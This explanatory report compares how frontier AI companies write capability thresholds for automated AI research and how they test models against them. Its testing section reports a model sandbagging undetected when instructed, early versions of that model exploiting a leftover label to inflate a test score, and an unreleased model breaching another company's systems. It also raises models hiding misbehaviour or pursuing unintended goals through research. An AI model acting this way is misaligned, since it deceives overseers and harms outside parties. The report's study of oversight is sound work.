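# Capability thresholds for AI companies and for individual models

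## What a capability threshold is and what it can apply to

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which stronger safeguards, review or limits should apply. One common threshold is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Once a model can do this, its developer has to guard it more closely than earlier models. Most thresholds in use today come from the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. Each company publishes a document, generally called a frontier safety policy, that states its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

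Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, which means using AI to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

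### The if-then form

Nearly all of these policies rest on a conditional promise that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards will be in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an early full statement of the idea, gives an example involving weapons. Its "tripwire capability" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may offer a model with this ability only through channels where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because whoever holds the weights can strip out the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that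 cannot do both should neither release the model nor store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when early tests come close to the tripwire.

Capability thresholds are attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the tripwire capability next year can expect safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond what it takes to run the tests.

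In February 2026 Anthropic, which wrote the first policy, softened the "then". It split its policy into measures that it will take whatever its competitors do and more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to take alone (Anthropic 2026). It worries that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Its remaining promises vary by threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic still promises specific protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, such as software that screens for dangerous content. At its automated-research threshold, it promises to pursue goals from a public roadmap, but it describes these as targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

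### The steps of AI research, and the danger in automating them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four steps. First, a team chooses an idea to test from among many other ideas, such as whether showing a model its training data in a different order would make it better at mathematics. It then designs the experiment, which includes writing and debugging the code and collecting or generating the data. Next, it runs the experiment, which can mean pressing a button or spreading the job over thousands of chips and watching for crashes. Finally, it analyses the results and uses what it learns to come up with the next idea.

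AI helps with some parts of AI research more than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, separates the work of research scientists (hypotheses, priorities, puzzling results) from that of research engineers (code, bugs, keeping runs alive). At the time of the workshop, most of AI's value was in engineering. Its role has grown since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and that its agents, AI programs that act over many steps, now delegate hours of work to other agents. The amount of code shipped is a poor measure of research progress, but it does show that AI now does much of the coding. The far end of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human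 involved. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet reached that point.

A weapons threshold marks an ability that someone could use to kill people. Skill at writing training code is not such an ability, so a separate threshold for AI research needs justification.

Part of the argument is that a better model speeds up research, which yields a better model, and the loop repeats. Every dangerous ability then arrives sooner, including those with their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives this as one reason for concentrating on AI research ahead of other fields. Passing laws and retraining workers take years, and faster progress in AI does not shorten that time. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may fall behind even inside the company, because its success is harder to measure. Benchmark scores rise when a model gets better at coding, but a model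 can appear to have become safer when it is hiding its misbehaviour.

The rest of the argument is about oversight, which Chan and colleagues define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They call the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets the oversight gap. Automation can increase the oversight needed, because AI researchers produce more code and decisions per day to check, and each decision carries higher stakes if the next model is a bigger advance. It can also reduce the oversight provided, because the people who remain lose the hands-on familiarity that used to help them spot errors. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies in this direction even if the companies dislike the effects. Several workshop participants raised a worse possibility, in which a model with goals that its developers did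 not intend uses the research process to pursue them. Much of this would happen under internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release, so outsiders might notice little until the resulting systems appeared.

Automated research could also turn out to be easier to oversee, because AI agents leave extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human staff would not accept. Automation also frees researchers to check results, though Chan and colleagues concede that companies may use that time to make models more capable. At the workshop, some participants expected research to accelerate rapidly, while others expected an early plateau. One argument for the plateau is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the overall speedup. If AI did nine tenths of the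 research instantly, the remaining tenth would still limit the overall speedup to a factor of ten.

Newer evidence has shifted this dispute but not settled it. METR, a nonprofit, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with humans still in control of the process. A near doubling is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is just another software tool, but it is also what one would see if the pace were on its way to levelling off at three or four times the old rate. Anthropic's chief executive treats the danger as current. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,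 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Model, system and company

A capability threshold can apply to a model, a system or a company, in order from narrowest to widest. The model is the trained weights and what they can do. The system is the model plus the tools, software and run-time computing power around it. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joins a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and it became the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero day", a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements like this, which come from something other than a better base model. The company includes its staff, its chips and its way of working.

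A model-level threshold applies to a single model and is judged by what that model can do in tests. A company-level threshold applies to a developer as a whole and is judged by its research output, resources or rate of progress. A system, meaning a model together with its tools, falls between the two. Testers often include it in the model-level judgement by giving the model good tools before they test it.

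A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether a threshold applies to a model or to a company. Two companies, Alder and Birch, use the same model, which Alder trained and licensed to Birch. Alder has a thousand researchers, a hundred thousand chips for experiments, and in-house software that lets the model write code, launch runs and read the results by itself. Birch has forty researchers and two thousand chips, and its staff use the model in a chat window and copy the code across by hand.

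The ideal test for a biological-weapons threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment paper describes it, would give reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and access to the model, then compare their success at making a weapon with that of a similar group without the model. Nobody can run that test, but researchers can approximate it with harmless substitutes. Alder's hundred thousand chips and Birch's forty researchers are irrelevant here, because the person whose abilities matter is an outsider with an account or a stolen copy. Both companies should therefore get nearly the same result. Small differences may remain because the outsider uses a finished product. If Alder's version can search the literature and work on a question for hours, and Birch's cannot, Alder's customers may get somewhat further.

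With an AI-research threshold, the chips and the researchers go straight into the calculation. Suppose that one research idea takes the following number of days to pass through the four steps (all the figures are made up):

| Step | Alder, without the model | Alder, with it | Birch, without the model | Birch, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the idea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Designing the experiment | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
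| Running it | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Analysing the results | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 20 | 16 |

The model makes Alder's cycle 2.5 times as fast and Birch's 1.25 times as fast. If the threshold were set at double the old pace, Alder would cross it and Birch would not, even though both companies run the same weights. Birch is mainly short of experiment compute, the computing power a company uses for research experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers, so its jobs wait in a queue. Even if Birch copied all of Alder's software, its cycle would still take 14 days, a speedup of about 1.4 times.

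Researcher uplift and effective scaleup are easy to confuse with the pace of research. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. At Alder, the design step is ten times as fast, but the whole research cycle is only 2.5 times as fast. Effective scaleup is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency over a period. If a company triples both in a year, its effective scaleup is nine. Faster research cycles mainly speed up growth in algorithmic efficiency, so Alder's 2.5 would not translate directly into models that improve 2.5 times as fast.

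Rewording the threshold can reverse which of the two companies meets it first. For example, the threshold might cover any model that could replace a company's entire research staff. If Birch's forty people do simpler work than Alder's thousand, the model would meet the threshold at Birch first, even though the pace of Birch's research would barely change.

This favours company-level thresholds for only some safeguards. Birch has to guard its copy of the weights as well as Alder does, because a wealthy state that stole them would run them on its own chips and would not be limited by Birch's slow queue. But Alder needs to check AI-written work far more than Birch does, because only Alder lets the model launch experiments unattended. Goemans and colleagues likewise want controls on systems and companies to supplement controls on models, and they expect controls on models to stay important.

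Anyone who writes a threshold for AI research has to decide whether to define it for a company or for an individual model. Legislators face the same decision, since they can choose entity-based regulation, which applies to developers based on their own features, such as total spending, rather than the features of a particular model.

They also have to ask whether anyone can detect a crossing before harm follows. A leading indicator changes before the crossing. At Alder, this might be a test of how well the model designs experiments. A lagging indicator, such as a year's record of Alder's progress, changes only afterward. Even a company with inside access can struggle to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic acknowledges that its models have clearly approached some thresholds while it remained unsure whether they had passed them, and that laboratory studies of biological risk take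 so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

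## Thresholds that ask what a model can do

The simplest way to write a threshold for automated AI research is to name a job and check whether a model could do it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all written thresholds like this, each for a different job.

### Four companies and the jobs they chose

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. The higher level was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which concerns the pace of progress. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who only works remotely. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic rewrote the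 policy in February 2026 and now uses a threshold based on the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it has as much impact as if each of the company's researchers had gained a very capable "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, indicated by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a sustained jump in how fast OpenAI produces new generations of models, which measures the company rather than a model.

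At the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. At High, the only specific measure it lists is tighter security. OpenAI treats High mainly as an early warning, and wants to have made good progress by then on the safety research and security needed at Critical. The High level for cybersecurity is stricter, because OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving if it uses the model on a large scale inside the company. The same protection seems to suit a model that assists every researcher at OpenAI, but the High level for self-improvement does not require it.

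The wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI plans to change it. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. By August it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework would have to evolve. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching Critical levels. The model that prompted the rewrite was dangerous because of its hacking ability. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

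In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the "automation" level for AI research when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost. A separate "acceleration" level concerns the pace of AI progress.

Meta's first policy, from February 2025, had no threshold for AI research. Its replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, lists autonomous AI research as one of several abilities that could leave Meta unable to check a model's safety before deployment, because new abilities might appear faster than the company can test for them. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it can, Meta runs harder tests to see whether the model can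 do research tasks typical of "a senior research engineer improving AI capabilities at Meta", or whether AI progress has sped up substantially from historical rates.

Meta uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to judge whether progress has sped up. It counts progress as substantially faster if a model reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, in several fields, and for at least two recent benchmarks in each field over an 18-month period. This is an odd way to detect automated research, since a model might top every new benchmark because Meta had bought more chips, even if no AI was involved in the research. The measured pace would also fall if new benchmarks became harder.

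A model that passes Meta's harder tests undergoes further analysis, which classifies its risk as high or critical. Meta may proceed at either level if it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk. Under the 2025 policy, the instruction was "Do not release" for high risk and "Stop" for critical risk.

### Whose researchers?

Applying these levels requires knowing how a particular company works, even though they sound like facts about a model. To use AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to know what its own junior researchers did. If it handed routine coding to its models and then hired only juniors with a talent for picking experiments, the entry-level job would become harder to automate, and the threshold would rise without anyone editing the policy. A threshold based on current staff tends to stay just above the model's abilities, because the staff keep whatever work the model can't yet do.

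OpenAI prevents this drift by fixing its baseline at 2024, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year. Researchers who have worked alongside AI agents for two years may not know how much they would get done without them, and recent hires did not work at OpenAI in 2024, so they have no baseline there to compare against.

OpenAI's High level also depends on impact, and an assistant's impact depends on the company. Suppose that at Alder and Birch, the two imaginary companies that run the same model, a good human assistant would cut the design of an experiment from five days to two and the analysis from two days to one. The model makes the same cuts at Birch, so it reaches High there, even though Birch's research cycle only shrinks from 20 days to 16. At Alder, a human assistant would shorten the cycle from 10 days to 6 and the model shortens it to 4, so it also reaches High. The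 wording is fair to the model, because a human assistant at Birch would wait in the same queue for chips. But the model gets the same rating at both companies, although it makes research 2.5 times as fast at Alder and only 1.25 times as fast at Birch.

Google DeepMind's wording makes the threshold depend partly on cost. A model that could replace a research team at ten times the cost would not count, but it might start to count if computing became cheaper, even if its abilities stayed the same. The word "any" is also ambiguous. If it means at least one team, a model only has to be able to replace the team with the most routine work. If it means every team, the model must also be able to replace the team whose work is hardest to automate, which might take years longer.

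Ranking the levels by seniority, with Anthropic's junior researcher at the bottom and Meta's senior engineer near the top, would be a mistake. To replace a junior researcher completely, as AI R&D-4 requires, a model has to do every part of the job, including learning from colleagues and noticing when a project has gone wrong. A mid-career assistant, the standard for OpenAI's High level, can be very useful while leaving those things to the person it assists. A model might well reach High before AI R&D-4.

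OpenAI has proposed something close to a threshold that doesn't refer to workers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They suggest that the whole industry adopt a series of capability thresholds, with each developer showing that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes the next one. They would set the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

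Perplexity doesn't depend on any company's staff, but it has other problems. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A perplexity score also doesn't show whether a model can run an experiment, while the job-based thresholds, though vague, describe what people are worried about.

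### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI's procedure shows how a company reaches a decision based on a phrase like "mid-career research engineer assistant." It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and also agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what AI can do.

Testers first try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses a question or lacks a tool will score below its real ability. OpenAI therefore uses its most powerful settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. Meta gives its agents enough computing that more would not help, and reads the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing in 2024, it found that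 some tests had left out basics such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the effect was probably small. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Testing a model's ability to do AI research requires a different kind of elicitation from testing its weapons capabilities. Under its rules, OpenAI tries to match what an attacker could get out of the model. But the people in a position to automate OpenAI's research are its own staff, who have private code, private tools and far more computing power than most attackers. A realistic test would have to copy their working conditions.

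Next the model works through a suite of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of the GPT-6 Astra model in September, describes five tests of self-improvement:

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
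| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster, using one chip | Share of the original training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw open-source model in five hours, using one chip | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and a finished version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computing |

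A score means little without a human comparison. On NanoGPT the best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it cuts training time by nearly three quarters. Each bug in the debugging test originally took OpenAI's experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The comparison is more direct in biology, where OpenAI gave 19 scientists with PhDs the same questions about laboratory protocols. It used the 80th-percentile scientist's score, 54%, as its indicative threshold. An indicative threshold is a score, chosen in advance, that suggests a model may have reached a capability level.

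Astra fixed 32 of the 41 bugs in the debugging test (78.05%), which was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the indicative threshold for High. A mid-career engineer seeing the same bugs for the first time might not have fixed all of them either. Without that engineer's score, it is hard to tell how far Astra is from the assistant that the High level describes.

Finally, OpenAI's staff compile the results into a report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The committee either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which might include expert testing or an outside evaluation. It weighs all the available evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. For example, Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High biological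 capability. OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative, and it treated the model as High as a precaution.

### What these tests do well

A test of one model can be repeated on another. For example, OpenAI can give the same 41 bugs to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and see which fixes more. A model's effect on a company can't be tested this way, because the company can't repeat the same year without the model.

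A company can also run the test before release, early enough for a model-level threshold to change what the company does. The best example so far is in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI decided that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In response, it extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools and kept many Astra jobs paused until they met a tougher security standard.

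A model can be dangerous before its release, however. Axios reported that before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Danger before release matters even more for automated research, which takes place inside the company from the start, so a model tested just before its release may already have spent months writing its developer's code.

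The remaining advantage is that outsiders can, in principle, check the result. Two outside organisations tested Astra: SecureBio tested its biological abilities and Irregular its hacking abilities. OpenAI ran the self-improvement tests itself. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, criticises the same gap in the testing of the earlier GPT-5.5, for which self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Outsiders could repeat some of the tests, such as NanoGPT, which needs only a single chip. But they would need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat the tests that most resemble its actual research, which use its private bugs or its own hardware.

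### Where they stop working

The most familiar problem is saturation, where models score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates better models from worse ones. OpenAI dropped an older self-improvement test, Monorepo-Bench, because it was becoming saturated. It dropped another, OPQA, after finding that some of the problems had no solution under the test conditions. It also rebuilt MLE-Bench, replacing saturated problems with newer ones, and it describes the rebuilt version as closer to saturation than the original. Replacing a saturated test makes it possible to separate models again, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Unless the company reruns its old models on the new test, it can't tell how quickly it is approaching the threshold.

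METR measures progress in a unit meant to outlast any one test, but it has run into a related problem. That unit, a model's time horizon, is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

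METR measures a task's length by having people attempt it, and a 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days. Each time task length doubles, the next set of tasks becomes about twice as expensive to calibrate. Human performance is also ceasing to be the top of the scale, since models now usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The remaining work is hard to score, so METR found models improving at it too but can't put a precise number on the improvement.

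These figures suggest that Meta's two-hour checkpoint no longer filters out many models. Meta requires consistent success, which is stricter than success half the time, but a model with a 27-hour horizon very probably succeeds consistently on two-hour tasks. Most new frontier models will therefore go on to the harder tests, where Meta has to decide what counts as typical work for a senior engineer.

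The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes a much higher bar. It would replace OpenAI's Critical level with a rule that development halts when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon has passed two months. This rule would be clearer than "superhuman research-scientist agent", and it wouldn't measure models against a single company's staff. If two months means about 330 working hours, and the time horizon keeps doubling at its present rate, models would reach the threshold in about thirteen months, near the end of 2027. But to apply the rule, somebody would first have to build a set of two-month tasks and pay enough people to complete them.

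OpenAI's test tasks also differ from research. Every task in the suite has a goal that someone else chose and a way to tell whether the model has met it. The model starts the debugging test with the information that there is something to find, and OpenAI already knows the answer. But a researcher whose experiment has failed may not know whether the cause is a bug or a bad idea. OpenAI acknowledges that NanoGPT uses a small training setup and does not show that a model could design and operate a training run at the frontier. The suite also does not really test choosing which question to work on, which is the first step in AI research.

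The results also depend on the model performing as well as it can. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without detection. Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it would sandbag unprompted, but it does make a low score weaker evidence than it used to be. Scores can also be misleadingly high. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, early versions of Astra used a label that the test's designers had left in the software to work out how many answers were correct.

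The tests are mainly useful for showing that a model hasn't reached a level. If a model can't fix a simple bug, it can't replace a researcher, however the researcher's job is defined. Passing is much less informative, because a model might pass every test and still fail at parts of the job that nobody has managed to turn into a test. As scores rise, a company can no longer easily rule the level out, and it has no equally easy way to confirm that the model has reached it.

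In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4. But it wrote that confidently ruling out the level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model reached the threshold. Judging whether one model is clearly more capable than another is much easier than judging whether it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Two weeks later it published its rewritten policy, which no longer included AI R&D-4.

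## Thresholds that measure the company's research as a whole

When Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4 in February 2026, it kept a threshold for automated research but no longer tied it to a junior researcher's job. The current wording is in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic does not appear to have replaced that version since, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still used it in mid-November.

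The threshold covers research in any field where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. Anthropic worries about AI systems that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in these fields. For now it assesses only AI research, where it thinks models are probably strongest and where their abilities are easier to measure.

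A company can cross the threshold by meeting either of two tests. The replacement test is whether models could do the work of its whole research staff. The doubling test is based on how fast AI is improving.

### The replacement test

Anthropic's models would meet this test if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. This is far harder than AI R&D-4, which covered only entry-level staff. The models would have to replace even the company's best scientist, and they would fail if a single essential task still required people. The test is more lenient in one respect. Anthropic refers to its models in the plural, so several specialised models could presumably meet it together.

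If these staff cost $1 billion a year, models would meet the threshold only if they could do all the same work for $5 billion a year or less. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose a factor of five, but a generous allowance makes sense when computing costs are falling. If the cost of running a model of a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a fivefold premium would disappear in about eighteen months. Google DeepMind's automation level requires roughly comparable cost, so the same premium would delay reaching that level by about eighteen months.

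The replacement test alone would miss a lot of research acceleration. At the imaginary company Alder, the model makes the research cycle 2.5 times as fast while people still choose every idea. Alder still needs those people, so it would not meet the test, however fast its research became.

### What counts as double

The doubling test is met only if several conditions all hold. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, meaning how good AI is overall rather than at one kind of task. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.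 Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year multiplies training compute by 3 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, for an effective scaleup of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled if the company achieves roughly an 81-fold scaleup in a single year. Because this growth compounds, the rate depends on the logarithm of the scaleup. The logarithm of 81 is twice that of 9, whereas an 18-fold scaleup in a year would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate.

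A company could get to 81 in very different ways:

| Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Effective scaleup | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | No, this is the baseline |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | Yes, if automation plausibly explains the efficiency gains |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Arguable, since chips supply half of the speedup |
| 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | No, the company bought more chips |

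If compute keeps growing 3-fold a year, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of efficiency gains in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Automation mainly improves efficiency, so doubling overall progress in this example means tripling the rate of progress in the part that automation can influence. The test gets harder as compute's share of past progress rises. If compute had supplied two thirds of past progress, efficiency would have to improve four times as fast as before.

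The example measures progress by effective scaleup, but the test is about capabilities. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. If every 9-fold scaleup adds the same number of points to the index, a year of 81-fold scaleup will add twice as many points as a year of 9-fold scaleup, as the example assumes. It will add less than twice as many if later points take more scaleup than earlier ones.

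Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, which is a weaker condition. Suppose AI tools doubled every researcher's output, and this doubled the pace of efficiency gains, so that efficiency grew 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. With compute still growing 3-fold, the scaleup would be 27-fold, and overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. Even that is optimistic, because researchers with twice as many ideas would still share the same chips, and they probably tried their most promising ideas first. If doubling their output made efficiency gains only 1.4 times as fast, the scaleup would be about 14-fold, and overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast as the baseline.

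Amdahl's law lowers the figure again if AI speeds up only part of the job. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that the law limits even the amount of code a company can produce, if everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. People who spent half their time coding could then produce at most twice as much code.

At Anthropic, employees' productivity seems to have risen much more than the pace of progress. In informal polls, employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that the pace of progress in October 2026 was about double the earlier pace. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But even if employees had overestimated their productivity by a factor of three, it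 would have quadrupled while the pace of progress doubled.

### How Anthropic arrived at this wording

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also used the idea of two years' progress in one. The higher of its two levels for AI research required an observed or projected one-year increase in the effective compute of the world's most capable model equal to two years of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was an increase of roughly 1,000-fold in one year.

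Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 24 February 2026, kept the 2018–2024 reference period but no longer included the calculation. It set the threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it had meant the rate of improvement, and clarified the wording in version 3.1 on 2 April.

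Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the replacement test and the clause about automation as the cause. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.0 had required Anthropic to judge how a model could affect the pace of research, and version 3.1 also let it consider the pace itself, so much of the threshold came to apply to the company rather than the model. These changes go beyond the minor clarification Anthropic presented them as, and Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog.

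Version 3.4 closed a gap in version 3.1's doubling test, which only compared progress with what it would have been without AI. Suppose a company's effective scaleup has been 9-fold a year. Good ideas then become harder to find, which would cut it to 3-fold without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. A 9-fold increase is two successive 3-fold increases, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This meets the version 3.1 test even though progress is no faster than before.

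Anthropic decided that this case should not count, and added the comparison with the fastest past rate. It also now requires that further acceleration seem likely, not just possible, because the trend may continue without accelerating if whatever is slowing research keeps cancelling out the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

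This makes sense if the danger is speed, but automated research also raises concerns about oversight. A company that needs AI just to maintain its old pace has handed over as much of its research as one that is speeding up. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage if they had the wrong goals. That threshold partly addresses the concern about oversight, although Anthropic's plan for it is mainly to report on the risk.

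### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also has a test based on speed, which is one of two ways a model can reach its Critical level for self-improvement. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same progress took about twenty weeks in 2024.

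In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the acceleration level applies once people have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result.

| | Anthropic, doubling test | OpenAI, Critical level | Google DeepMind, acceleration level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed required | Double | Five times | "Substantially" faster |
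| Compared with | The expected rate without AI, and the fastest past rate without AI | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial part of the cause | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model causes the acceleration |
| Do forecasts count? | Yes | No | No |

OpenAI's threshold is much higher than it looks next to Anthropic's. If the normal scaleup is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times that rate would mean 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The conversion is loose because OpenAI measures generations, not effective scaleup, and gives only an example of a generation, not a definition. Companies also choose their own version numbers, so someone at OpenAI would have to judge whether a new model was as big a step as o3.

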